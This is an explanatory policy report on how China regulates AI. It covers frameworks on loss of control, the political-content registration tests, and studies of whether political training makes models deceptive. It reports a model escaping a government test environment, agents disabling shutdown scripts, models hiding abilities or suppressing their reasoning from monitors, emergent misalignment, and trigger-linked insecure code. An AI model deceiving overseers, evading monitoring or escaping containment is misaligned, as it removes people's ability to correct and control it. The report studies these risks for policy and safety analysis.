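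TC260 calls promoting innovation the "first priority" of AI governance. In the same sentence it calls risk prevention the starting point and the goal, and gives development and security equal weight. Official wording like this allows emphasis on either one. In its more detailed principles, TC260 asks regulators to tolerate mistakes in new technology and to use sandboxes, which are supervised trials under relaxed rules, but to act promptly on risks to human survival. It does not explain what regulators should do in the hard case for misalignment, where a risk is serious but uncertain and acting on it would hold back an important product. Sheehan and Singer judge that Beijing currently gives development more weight, in both practice and rhetoric.

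In November 2025 CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, published a safety report in which it prioritized AI risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology behind it. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, CAICT gave a medium-to-low priority to loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work). It considered the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, and the technology immature. It gave data leaks from chatbots in some industries a medium priority because they are much more likely, although they do less harm.

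This is a reasonable way to plan next year's inspections, but it is poorly suited to a danger that may be irreversible, because preparation has to start before the danger looks likely. CAICT partly recognised this by calling for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Its ranking also predates the July 2026 break-in, and its criteria imply that the priority should rise as the technology matures. Concordia AI reported that CAICT had added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark by February 2026. The ranking also should not be read as the view of the whole party-state. ChinAI, a translation newsletter, notes that the report's four authors came from CAICT, an industry alliance, the industry ministry and the police ministry. None came from the CAC, which oversees the frameworks.

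### What Xi has said

In his April 2025 speech to the Politburo, Xi described AI's risks as "unprecedented" and called for emergency management of AI. Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed the Politburo for that session, warned a few months later that AI might escape control by improving itself, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* on that summer's World AI Conference. The leaders therefore heard from someone with this concern, although his later warning is not evidence of what he told them.

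In September 2025 TC260 issued guidelines for AI emergencies. They set four levels of severity and explain how to contain an incident and report it to regulators. AI Safety in China describes them as part of the effort that Xi asked for. The guidelines cover the familiar dangers of harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks. An example of the most severe level is mass misinformation that threatens national security. The guidelines don't mention loss of control, even though a framework published a week earlier had described AI competing with humanity for control.

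Xi was more direct in July 2026, when he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control" and that the authorities should watch closely for its intrinsic and derivative risks, according to The Straits Times. TC260 used almost the same phrase about human control in version 3.0 two months later.

If Angela Huyue Zhang is right that regulators follow the leadership closely, one sentence from Xi may influence them more than a long technical document. But he has not publicly told officials to accept slower growth or a weaker position against the United States to keep AI under control.

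### From a policy on agents to a mandatory standard

Official texts come closest to setting requirements on loss of control when they deal with AI agents. On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the planning commission and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Under the policy, developers are to improve their ability to detect improper behaviour by an agent, intervene, block it and recover from it. Users should know which decisions an agent makes on its own and keep the final say.

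The phrase seems to mean that an agent in use does something improper and its operator cannot stop it in time. This danger is much narrower than an AI competing with humanity for power, and so much easier to regulate. Reuters describes the policy's demands on developers as requirements. But *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, a law-firm note on Mondaq, classes the text as a policy document that shows where regulators are heading. If the note is right, a company does not break the law just by failing to meet the policy's demands.

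In the spring of 2026, TC260 published a 90-page report that identified 11 threats from AI agents and proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Most of the report concerns ordinary operating problems, such as leaked data, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to the next. It also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

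On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about advanced models that escape sandboxes (here, isolated test environments), get around safety limits and attack real systems. In August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had escaped a British government test environment. Two weeks after Wang's warning, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, also wrote about dangerous models, but the examples Reuters reported were American, from Anthropic and OpenAI, and his concern was the threat to China's infrastructure. It is easier for officials to discuss the danger as foreign, but a domestic regulator has to look for it in Chinese products.

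China has also begun to draft a mandatory national standard for the safety of agents. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, says it would be the first of its kind in the world, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Developers could then no longer treat the advice on agents as optional. How much the standard would reduce misalignment depends on details that are still undecided, especially whether developers must prove that an agent stops when told to, and whether anyone else repeats the test. Existing standards allow developers to commission an outside safety assessment but do not require them to.

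### The laws

China added an article on AI, Article 20, to its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. Under it, the state will support AI research, supply data and computing power, and improve ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety oversight. AI Safety in China points out that the article is in a chapter on support and promotion and creates no new duties for developers.

In April 2026, the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued a stronger rule, on the ethics of AI research. Universities, institutes and companies must set up ethics committees that review projects before they go ahead, and certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts. The drafters removed an exemption for institutions where conditions did not permit a committee. The rule covers research inside firms, so it could matter for misalignment. But the first reviewer is usually the firm's own committee, and how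 closely it will examine a model for deception depends on detailed standards that CAICT and another state institute are still planning.

The State Council announced plans for a general AI law in 2023. Later legislative plans have been vaguer, and three groups of scholars have written their own drafts. The most recent, from Nanjing University in April 2026, is 13 pages long, less than half the length of the other two, and leaves the details to later regulations. That same month, two articles in state media argued against a unified law, one of them on the grounds that conditions were "not ripe". In August a foreign ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into AI legislation, but neither his statement nor the earlier plans amount to a timetable.

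Zhou Hui, who led one of the earlier drafts, has made the proposal most relevant to loss of control. He wants a law that lets the State Council suspend the development or deployment of AI that could threaten human survival, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. Chinese officials can already stop a company without such a law, but the law would define when they should act and give them a legal basis to cite if a powerful ministry objected. Zhou admits that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether a general law is needed.

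### Real concern, diplomacy or a wish list

Some observers may suspect that these texts are written mainly for foreigners. TC260 produced the first framework to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic programme, and Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) gives the same purpose for the whole series. The frameworks have official English translations. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman cited version 3.0 the day after it appeared, when journalists asked about American warnings of AI catastrophe. Version 3.0 is useful to a government that wants to look responsible while rejecting American calls for a slowdown.

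Sheehan and Singer considered this reading of version 2.0 and concluded that its main audience was domestic. TC260 released it at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before a United Nations meeting at which China promoted a different AI initiative. Experts from government bodies, universities, Alibaba and Huawei helped to write it. Most importantly, within four months of releasing version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those standards were in force by the autumn of 2025. The content of version 3.0 also suggests a domestic audience, because it includes a chapter on how companies should develop their models and advice on cleaning up after an agent is retired, which are of little use to diplomats.

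The two purposes are compatible, and the domestic evidence shows that the drafters are seriously concerned. It is less clear how far the concern extends beyond them. In November 2025 experts at the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, proposed international procedures for suspending dangerous experiments and halting the deployment of models, but the official summaries of the main sessions barely mentioned AI. AI Safety in China interpreted this as a sign that experts, more than political leaders, were driving the discussion. Xi's statement of July 2026 is some evidence against that conclusion but does not disprove it.

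The evidence better supports the wish-list reading. The standards that took effect after version 1.0 were about labelling AI-generated content, a subject the CAC already cared about. Regulators can act quickly when they want a binding rule. The CAC published a draft regulation on AI companions, chatbots that offer emotional relationships, in December 2025 and the final version in April 2026, and the rules took effect in July. Loss of control first appeared in an official framework in September 2024, but two years later no binding rule required developers to test for it.

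Besides reluctance, the lack of reliable tests is part of the explanation. A regulator can check whether an app offers virtual partners to children, but nobody has a reliable test for a model that hides its abilities, and Sheehan and Singer describe the science of such measurements as immature everywhere. A badly designed mandatory test could do harm by giving companies an easy pass. The standard for agents will therefore be the best evidence yet of what Beijing intends. If it requires developers to show outside testers that people can interrupt an agent, and penalises failure, the drafters' concern will have become a legal requirement. If it covers only passwords, permissions and forbidden content, loss of control will still be addressed only in guidance.

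## How developers are made to uphold core socialist values, and what it costs

A Chinese developer can launch a model without following the official guidance on loss of control, but not without following the rules on political content. For a start-up building a text-only chatbot for the Chinese public, the political rules affect its work from the first batch of training data until long after the launch.

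### The Interim Measures of 2023

The start-up's duties come from the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires anyone who provides a generative AI service to uphold core socialist values. It bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, and it also covers violence, false information, discrimination, intellectual property and privacy.

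Registration under Article 17 applies to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this appears to include ordinary chatbots, though the wording might suggest otherwise. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that most generative AI models needed the CAC's approval before release, according to Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*.

Once a service has launched, Article 14 requires a firm that finds illegal output to stop it, retrain the model and report the matter to the authorities. This reporting duty covers only illegal content, so a firm would not have to report a model that deceived its engineers about something lawful. Regulators can suspend a service if the firm refuses to correct a problem or the case is serious.

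### Where the values enter the model

Two documents supply the technical detail. The first is TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), or TC260-003. Its successor, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps most of the earlier numbers. It is a recommended standard, as the T in its number indicates, but one of its stated uses is to support registration.

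The start-up begins with its training data. Before it collects text from a website or a supplier, it checks a sample, and it may not use the source if more than 5 percent of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy". It checks again after collection, then filters everything with keywords, classifiers (small models that sort text into categories) and human spot checks. Finally, it checks a sample of at least 4,000 items by hand, and at least 96 percent must be clean. It also runs an automated check on at least a tenth of the data, of which at least 98 percent must be clean. The training data therefore contains much less forbidden material than the open internet, though still some.

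Next, the start-up does supervised fine-tuning: it shows the model sample questions with approved answers and adjusts it until it answers the same way. In preference training, people or another model compare two answers, and the start-up trains its model to give answers more like the better one. The standards mention fine-tuning and reinforcement learning only in general terms and leave the method to the firm. They are stricter about the annotators who prepare the examples, who must follow separate rules for safety examples and ordinary ones. A second person must approve every safety example.

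Firms also place controls around the finished model. Keyword lists and classifiers check what users type, and the firm must suspend users who persist with forbidden questions. In 2024, TC260 set the limit at three such questions in a row or five in a day, but the 2025 standard lets each firm set its own limit. The keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries and be updated weekly. The firm also employs monitoring staff, whose duties include keeping up with national policy.

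The start-up cannot rely on these outer controls to pass the main test, so it has to train the values into the model. The pass mark for content applies to the model's original output, before other software processes it, so a filter that blocks a forbidden answer before it reaches the user should not count.

### The test, with a worked example

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The start-up must write at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each risk.

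| Group | Risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of core socialist values | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Harm to other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 20 | 40 |
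| Total | 31 | | 1,130 |

The firm decides how to spread the other 870 questions. It also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The second set must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model that refuses to discuss politics at all can't pass.

Suppose the start-up's model takes the test three times, with retraining in between. The results are invented, but the sample sizes and pass marks are the real minimums.

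| Test | Sample | Pass mark | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 1,000 | At least 900 | 930 | 950 | 945 |
| Refusals of questions it should refuse | 300 | At least 285 | 279 | 294 | 288 |
| Refusals of questions it should answer | 300 | At most 15 | 9 | 24 | 12 |
| Result | | | Fail | Fail | Pass |

On the first attempt the model refuses too few forbidden questions. The start-up trains it to be more careful, and it then refuses 8 percent of the legitimate ones, when the limit is 5 percent. The third version falls between the two. (The firm must also check the content with keywords or classifiers, again with a 90 percent pass mark.)

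The 90 percent mark is more lenient than it sounds because it is an average over all the risks. If 400 of the 2,000 questions concern core socialist values, a model could give forbidden answers to half of them, answer the rest of the test perfectly and still score 90 percent. The refusal test would probably catch such a model. If a risk has only 20 questions, a model could fail all of them and lose one percentage point.

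The standard also does little to separate training from testing. One measure it suggests is improving the model with a bank of risky questions and then retesting it, but it does not clearly require new questions for the retest. A model trained on the questions may pass without behaving as well on new ones.

### What happens at registration

If the start-up runs these tests itself, the 2024 document requires three senior people, including its legal representative, to sign the report. The start-up may report that it has not met a requirement, as long as it explains why and what it plans to do. On paper, then, registration depends heavily on self-assessment.

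The CAC also does its own testing. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that a special CAC team had carried out the audit in a conference room at the company's office, according to Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*. The company failed the first time without learning clearly why, asked other firms for advice, made some guesses and passed on the second attempt. The process took months. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values* adds that the review covers training data and safety processes as well as answers. *Communist AI?* (Davies, 2024) gives a similar account, but both articles draw on the same Financial Times story, so neither is independent confirmation.

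The Journal's sources said firms had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the party. Both figures are well above the written minimums. In December 2025, the Journal's Stu Woo described a 2,000-question ideological test, which matches the standard. The CAC may have lowered its demands, or the two reports may describe different stages of the process.

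Registration has become more routine. Singer and Sheehan count 64 generative AI services that firms filed with the CAC in 2023 and 238 in 2024. Woo reported that specialised agencies now help AI companies pass registration. This probably saves developers time, but it is an awkward precedent for safety testing, because an agency that learns what inspectors look for can prepare a model for the inspection without changing how it behaves elsewhere.

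### Which layers travel with published weights

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the trained parameters that anyone can then download and run. Some of the political controls remain in the downloaded models.

| Layer | Does it travel with the weights? |
|---|---|
| Data filtering | Its effect does, although the data stays with the developer |
| Fine-tuning and preference training | Yes, but others can retrain the model and remove some of it |
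| Keyword and classifier filters | No, whoever runs the model decides whether to add them |
| Live monitoring and suspension of users | No |
| Safety module on a phone or other device | No, it belongs to the service provider's software |

Tests of ordinary Chinese chatbots cannot show whether a response comes from training or an outside filter. Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes three chatbots that gave no information about Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who died in detention in 2017, but either training or a filter could explain the omission. China Media Project got closer to an answer by questioning a DeepSeek model through OpenRouter, a third-party provider. Asked in English to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, the model named none and replied that the Chinese government was working hard to preserve the culture of every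 ethnic group. DeepSeek was not running the service, so the answer most likely came from the model itself.

Removing this training is difficult. *Guided Intelligence* (Colville, Yang and colleagues) tested models from ten companies, including foreign models built on Chinese ones, and found none completely free of official guidance. Versions of DeepSeek that outsiders had modified to stop refusals still gave slanted answers. The study, funded by the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, was qualitative, so it shows that the guidance persists but not how often. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) cites a Ugandan chatbot, built on Alibaba's Qwen, that repeats Beijing's views and softens criticism of Uganda's government.

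The same division would apply to protections against misalignment. Whatever a developer trains into a model can remain after the model is published, but the developer's monitoring covers only its own service.

### Does this work crowd out alignment work?

The claim is that political compliance takes up time, money and skilled people that would otherwise go into preventing misalignment. Writing the minimum 3,000 questions would take 500 hours at ten minutes each, and the smallest permitted manual checks, which cover 5,600 items, would take about 93 hours at a minute each. Together, that is roughly 15 weeks of work for one person. Using the Journal's figures, writing the questions alone would take between two and seven person-years, though a firm could buy many of them or generate them with a model.

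ByteDance or Alibaba would hardly notice such a cost, but a start-up might. The estimate leaves out data filtering, retraining and permanent monitoring staff, which are probably more expensive. For a start-up with little cash, waiting months for approval could hurt more than the compliance work.

These reports do not measure the trade-off inside firms between political compliance and alignment work. None gives a firm's headcount or budget for compliance, and none compares a firm's alignment work before and after registration. The Hangzhou employee's account is the closest they come to a developer describing the burden of compliance, and it concerns one anonymous firm in 2024. Colville and colleagues note that Chinese companies do not publish their security assessments, keyword lists or test questions.

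Even high spending on compliance would not prove the claim that it takes resources from alignment, because without registration, a firm in a price war might have put the same engineers on a faster model or a better app. A fair test would follow several developers, starting before August 2023, and count the people working on alignment, political compliance and capabilities each year. If alignment teams shrank as compliance teams grew, and did not shrink at similar firms outside the CAC's reach, the claim would have real support.

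The evidence on incentives is better. A firm cannot launch its model if it fails the political test, but it faces no penalty at registration for never checking the model for deception. Singer and Sheehan say that CAC audits focus strongly on politically sensitive questions and that many developers had fairly wide latitude over frontier safety. A manager with a launch date and one spare engineer therefore has a clear reason to assign that engineer to political compliance rather than safety.

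Officials also seem to focus mainly on speech. Colville and colleagues examined sample test questions apparently written by the standards committee. The only one about biological weapons asks how to accuse a country, without evidence, of developing them, and none tests whether a model would give information that could help someone commit suicide. Developers almost certainly have their own tests that go further, but the samples suggest what the regulator worries about. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports that the authorities took down nearly a million pieces of AI-generated content in three months, and that some officials feared too much regulation would hold Chinese AI back. If that fear leads Beijing to ease the political rules, developers will have more time but no stronger reason to spend it on alignment.

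### Could the same machinery serve alignment?

Defenders of the Chinese system can reply that political compliance has given developers skills that other safety work needs. They have learned to write hostile test questions, train a model on its failures and test it again after a major update. Article 19 of the Chinese central government's measures also requires them to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors, and a regulator concerned with misalignment would want the same explanations. An American developer that had never been inspected would have to learn some of these practices from scratch.

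Some of the people who helped write these rules have also written about AI safety, so Beijing would already have experts to draw on if it decided to test for misalignment. China Media Project found that two scientists who contributed to the 2025 standard had also written about international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan. TC260 lists Hong Yanqing, the professor who later wrote about its loss-of-control principle, among the main drafters of the 2024 document.

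The techniques transfer less well to testing for misalignment than the people do. Nearly all of the 31 risks concern what a model's data or answers contain, and none concerns the model's goals. An inspector can recognise a forbidden answer about Taiwan by reading it, but a model that hides its abilities gives answers that look normal. A keyword list won't flag them, and a classifier trained on forbidden speech is little better. An agent's dangerous behaviour may not appear in its answers at all, because it consists of actions such as copying files or disabling a shutdown script. Testing for such actions requires a simulated working environment and many hours of observation, so a bank of questions is not enough.

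Adding deception as a thirty-second risk would therefore achieve little. A model could fail all 20 deception questions out of 2,000 and still pass easily. Deception would need its own test and pass mark, as refusals already have. The CAC would also have to tell developers clearly why a model failed, since a firm that guesses and adjusts until its model passes may only teach the model to hide the problem better.

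Recent changes to the standards give only limited reason to expect them to expand into alignment. The State Administration for Market Regulation added a duty to inspect models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave differently. This is the closest the standard comes to requiring a search for concealed behaviour, although such inspections are usually meant to find sabotage by a person rather than a goal the model acquired in training. In 2024 TC260 told developers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, but it specified no test for these behaviours, and the 2025 standard does not include the warning among its requirements.

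## Experiments on what political training does to a model's honesty and safety

Political training could also change the model itself. A developer that trains a model to give false answers about the 1989 Tiananmen massacre might also be teaching it to deceive people about other things, such as whether its code is safe or whether it followed an instruction. If so, Chinese content rules would raise the risk of misalignment even at firms with plenty of engineers. Researchers have thoroughly documented the political answers, but few have tested whether the dishonesty spreads to other topics, and the evidence that it does is weak.

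### Refusals, evasions and falsehoods

Pan and Xu's peer-reviewed 2026 paper, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, compared how four Chinese models and five American ones responded to 145 questions about Chinese politics, mostly in 100 separate conversations each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM, an early model from the company now called Z.ai, 10 percent. No American model refused more than 3 percent. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology cannot explain all of the gap.

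False answers were rarer. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8 percent, were within the American range, although a model that refuses most questions has fewer chances to be wrong. One Chinese model described internet censorship as management "in accordance with the law" and left out the Great Firewall. Another described the dissident Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. That answer is odd enough that it may be an ordinary error by a model trained on little text about Liu.

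These responses would teach a model different habits.

| Response | What the user can tell | Does rewarding it train deception? |
|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | The model is withholding something | No |
| Refusal with a false excuse, such as not knowing | Nothing | Yes |
| Evasion | Often nothing, because the answer looks complete | Partly, since true statements can still mislead |
| False statement | Nothing, without checking elsewhere | Yes, if the model has the correct fact |

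China's registration standard discourages the most honest of these by limiting refusals. A developer that can allow neither a frank answer nor a refusal has to train the model to give an approved answer.

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026), a single-author preprint, found a shift from refusal to slanted answers among Alibaba's small Qwen models. The April 2025 model refused 4 of 16 pointed questions in Chinese, while the two from February 2026 refused none but received the highest possible score for slant. This is only weak evidence of a trend, because the sample is tiny, an AI judge did the scoring, and an older Qwen model had refused only one question.

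Frank's human reviewers also found large differences between companies that work under the same law. They classed 94 percent of one Qwen model's Chinese answers as propaganda and 78 percent of those from a small DeepSeek model. Zhipu's GLM-4-9B produced no propaganda, answered accurately 88 percent of the time and otherwise mostly refused. Models from the same company can also differ. *R1dacted* (2025) tested 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek-R1 censors on DeepSeek-V3, released a month earlier. V3 censored about 13 percent of them, though choosing prompts that R1 censors exaggerates the gap. The rules evidently leave developers some choice about how much deception to train.

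### Whether the models still have the facts

A false answer is closer to a lie if the model can produce the true one under other conditions. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tested whether two Qwen3 models could do this. They wrote 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics and kept those that drew the least accurate answers, including 90 for the final test. Their figures therefore overstate how often the models mislead people in ordinary use. They checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts drawn from an uncensored model.

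The researchers then tried to recover the facts. For the smaller model, the best method was fine-tuning on examples of honesty that had nothing to do with China. Across ten answers to each question, the share of facts recovered rose from 26 to 73 percent. The examples contained none of those facts, so the model must already have had them. Simpler methods also worked, such as filling the conversation with 16 truthful answers on other subjects. These also worked on much larger models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba, though no method removed every falsehood.

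Casademunt and colleagues found the falsehoods easier to detect than they had expected. When they showed a censored model its own answer as if another model had written it and asked whether it was accurate, the censored model judged it almost as well as an uncensored one. Asking the model to confess was less reliable, and the smaller model confessed more often after true answers than after false ones.

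This is encouraging for auditors, because the political training seems shallow enough that unrelated training can partly undo it. But a model that hides something for its own reasons might be harder to expose. Removing the effects of political training can also damage a model. When Frank suppressed the internal signal for political sensitivity in one Qwen model, the model began to confuse Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor.

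Political training may also make models harder to monitor. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers read it for signs of deception. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked DeepSeek-R1 to comment on 646 sensitive topics in Chinese. According to Casademunt and colleagues' summary, the model systematically suppressed or rewrote its reasoning in the final output. Someone reading the reasoning would catch some of these omissions. But *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) reports that R1 skipped its reasoning in nearly every refusal, leaving nothing to read. Neither experiment shows whether R1 would also conceal information unrelated to politics.

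### How far the training spreads

The best evidence of any spread comes from *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), an experiment by CEIAS, a think tank in Slovakia. CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about Taiwan and each of 36 countries other than China. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 soon turned to the Communist Party's commitment to peaceful development. For the ten most affected topics, the table shows how often material about China, usually official positions, displaced much or all of the answer.

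| Model | Questions in English | Questions in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

So training meant for questions about China also affects answers about other countries. The effect seems limited to politics, since the models answered normally about food, geography, education and most economic and technical subjects. The author asked each question only once, through a service that may add its own instructions to a model, and used an AI model to score the answers.

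Qwen gave politically curated answers to 97.5 percent of the questions about Taiwan, including one about food, but seldom brought Chinese politics into answers about anywhere else. The effects of heavy political training can apparently be confined to a narrow range of topics. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in DeepSeek-R1, whose answers differed from those of a group of mostly Western models on 100 questions about China but not on 100 about American politics. Answers from a copy hosted by Amazon did not differ on either set, for reasons that are unclear.

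Frank compared two patterns in each model: how its internal activity differs between politically sensitive and neutral questions, and how it differs between harmful and harmless requests. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, the similarity stayed close to 0 in models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Microsoft. A Zhipu model reached 0.93 in its early layers with one set of political questions but only 0.16 with a broader set. Political censorship and the refusal of dangerous requests therefore seem to be mostly separate, which makes it less likely that training one disturbs the other. Frank did not measure the models' willingness to deceive.

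### Emergent misalignment

There is a known way for narrow training to change a model broadly. Emergent misalignment is the finding that training a model on one bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, and Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated and extended the experiment at OpenAI. It works like this:

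1. The researchers take a well-behaved model, GPT-4o, and 6,000 requests for help with Python code.
2. They pair each request with code that contains a security hole.
3. They fine-tune the model on these pairs, which contain nothing about morality or politics.
4. They ask unrelated questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers now express a wish to harm or control people, or recommend crimes.

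Training on correct code does not have this effect, but training on bad medical, legal or financial advice does. After GPT-4o was trained on wrong advice about car maintenance, it suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it reads before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the internal features that represent a malicious character, so the model answers other questions in that character too. Strengthening one such feature directly made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced the misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models and traced them to web pages about villains and domination.

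Political training would have to meet several conditions to have the same effect. One is that the model must already know the correct facts, because otherwise training it on false answers only teaches it incorrect history. Qwen and DeepSeek models seem to know the facts on many topics.

The model would also need to associate the approved answers with a bad character, which is doubtful. Insecure code and bad medical advice harm the person who asked for help. An answer about "win-win cooperation" sounds more like a foreign ministry spokesman, the character that appeared when CEIAS asked about other countries. A spokesman may mislead people about politics without sabotaging their software. On the other hand, good propaganda is subtle, and Wang and colleagues found that training on subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than training on obviously wrong advice.

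Finally, the training data would have to include enough political examples, and their effect would have to survive the rest of the training. Wang and colleagues needed only about 200 good examples to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the training data was ordinary conversation, and only one of six models trained on harmful advice became significantly misaligned. That model gave misaligned answers 18 percent of the time. Chinese developers mix political examples with far larger amounts of ordinary conversation, code and mathematics, which probably dilutes any effect. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that the effect is uneven and depends partly on what the model was like beforehand, so dilution may not protect every model equally.

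### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

The best-known claim that political training affects a model's work on other tasks is in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, which the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike published in November 2025. CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks and varied a phrase in the instructions that described who or what the code was for. The share of programs with vulnerabilities was 19 percent when the instructions left this out and 27.2 percent when they said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote less secure code when the instructions mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

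CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek's published weights itself, so the company's filters outside the model could not affect the results. It tested 121 versions of the instructions, including some that mentioned American companies and some with neutral descriptions such as a healthcare provider, and ran every task five times with each version. An AI model graded the resulting programs. It was 91 percent accurate at spotting vulnerable code on the 85 programs that a person also graded.

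The Tibet result is weaker evidence than it looks. Running 50 tasks five times each produces 250 programs, so 27.2 percent is 68 vulnerable programs, about 20 more than the baseline rate would produce. If the baseline also comes from 250 programs, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3 percent of the time, or three or four times in 120 comparisons. CrowdStrike calls several of its results statistically significant but mentions no correction for the number of comparisons. However, the trigger words it singles out are all ones the party dislikes, which would be unlikely if the results were only noise.

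The company thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that pro-party training taught the model to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something negative, and that this might be a case of emergent misalignment, but it says it lacks the information to tell. The pattern differs from what Betley and colleagues found, since R1's code got worse only when a trigger word appeared.

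Other details fit the political explanation poorly. In CrowdStrike's earlier tests, code for the Islamic State had nearly twice as many flaws, as Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports. The Islamic State is not a particularly Chinese taboo, so R1 may simply write worse code for any customer with a bad reputation. CrowdStrike published baseline results for two Western models but not their results with trigger words, so readers cannot check whether their code also gets worse. CrowdStrike also found that a smaller version of R1, built on Meta's Llama, was often more biased than the full model. Casademunt and colleagues found that this smaller version produces far fewer political falsehoods. If political training caused the insecure code, the smaller version should have been less affected.

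An attempt to replicate the result failed. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gersonkroiz reports trying two of the trigger phrases on 20 tasks, five times each, with no noticeable difference. The result was the same with simpler grading and on 282 tasks from a security benchmark that needs no AI judge.

This failure is weak evidence too. If CrowdStrike's reported rates were correct, a test with 100 programs per phrase would miss the difference about 70 percent of the time, and one with 282 would miss it about a third of the time. In one experiment, the grader marked 85 percent of ordinary programs as vulnerable, which left little room for trigger words to raise the rate. According to the post, its authors had no security background and CrowdStrike had left out many details of its method.

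CrowdStrike sells cybersecurity and benefits when customers worry about insecure code. Its result may be right, but it needs outside confirmation, which it hasn't had. A simpler result in the same report is more convincing. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning, while Western models almost never refused.

### What ordinary commercial training teaches

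Western developers also train their models to withhold things. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. The finished model sounded politically neutral. It still had an internal representation of partisan differences, but that representation no longer affected its answers. Chinese training seems to suppress facts about Tiananmen in a similar way. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) reports that a Llama 3.1 model, like DeepSeek-R1, refuses political content that has negligible malicious intent.

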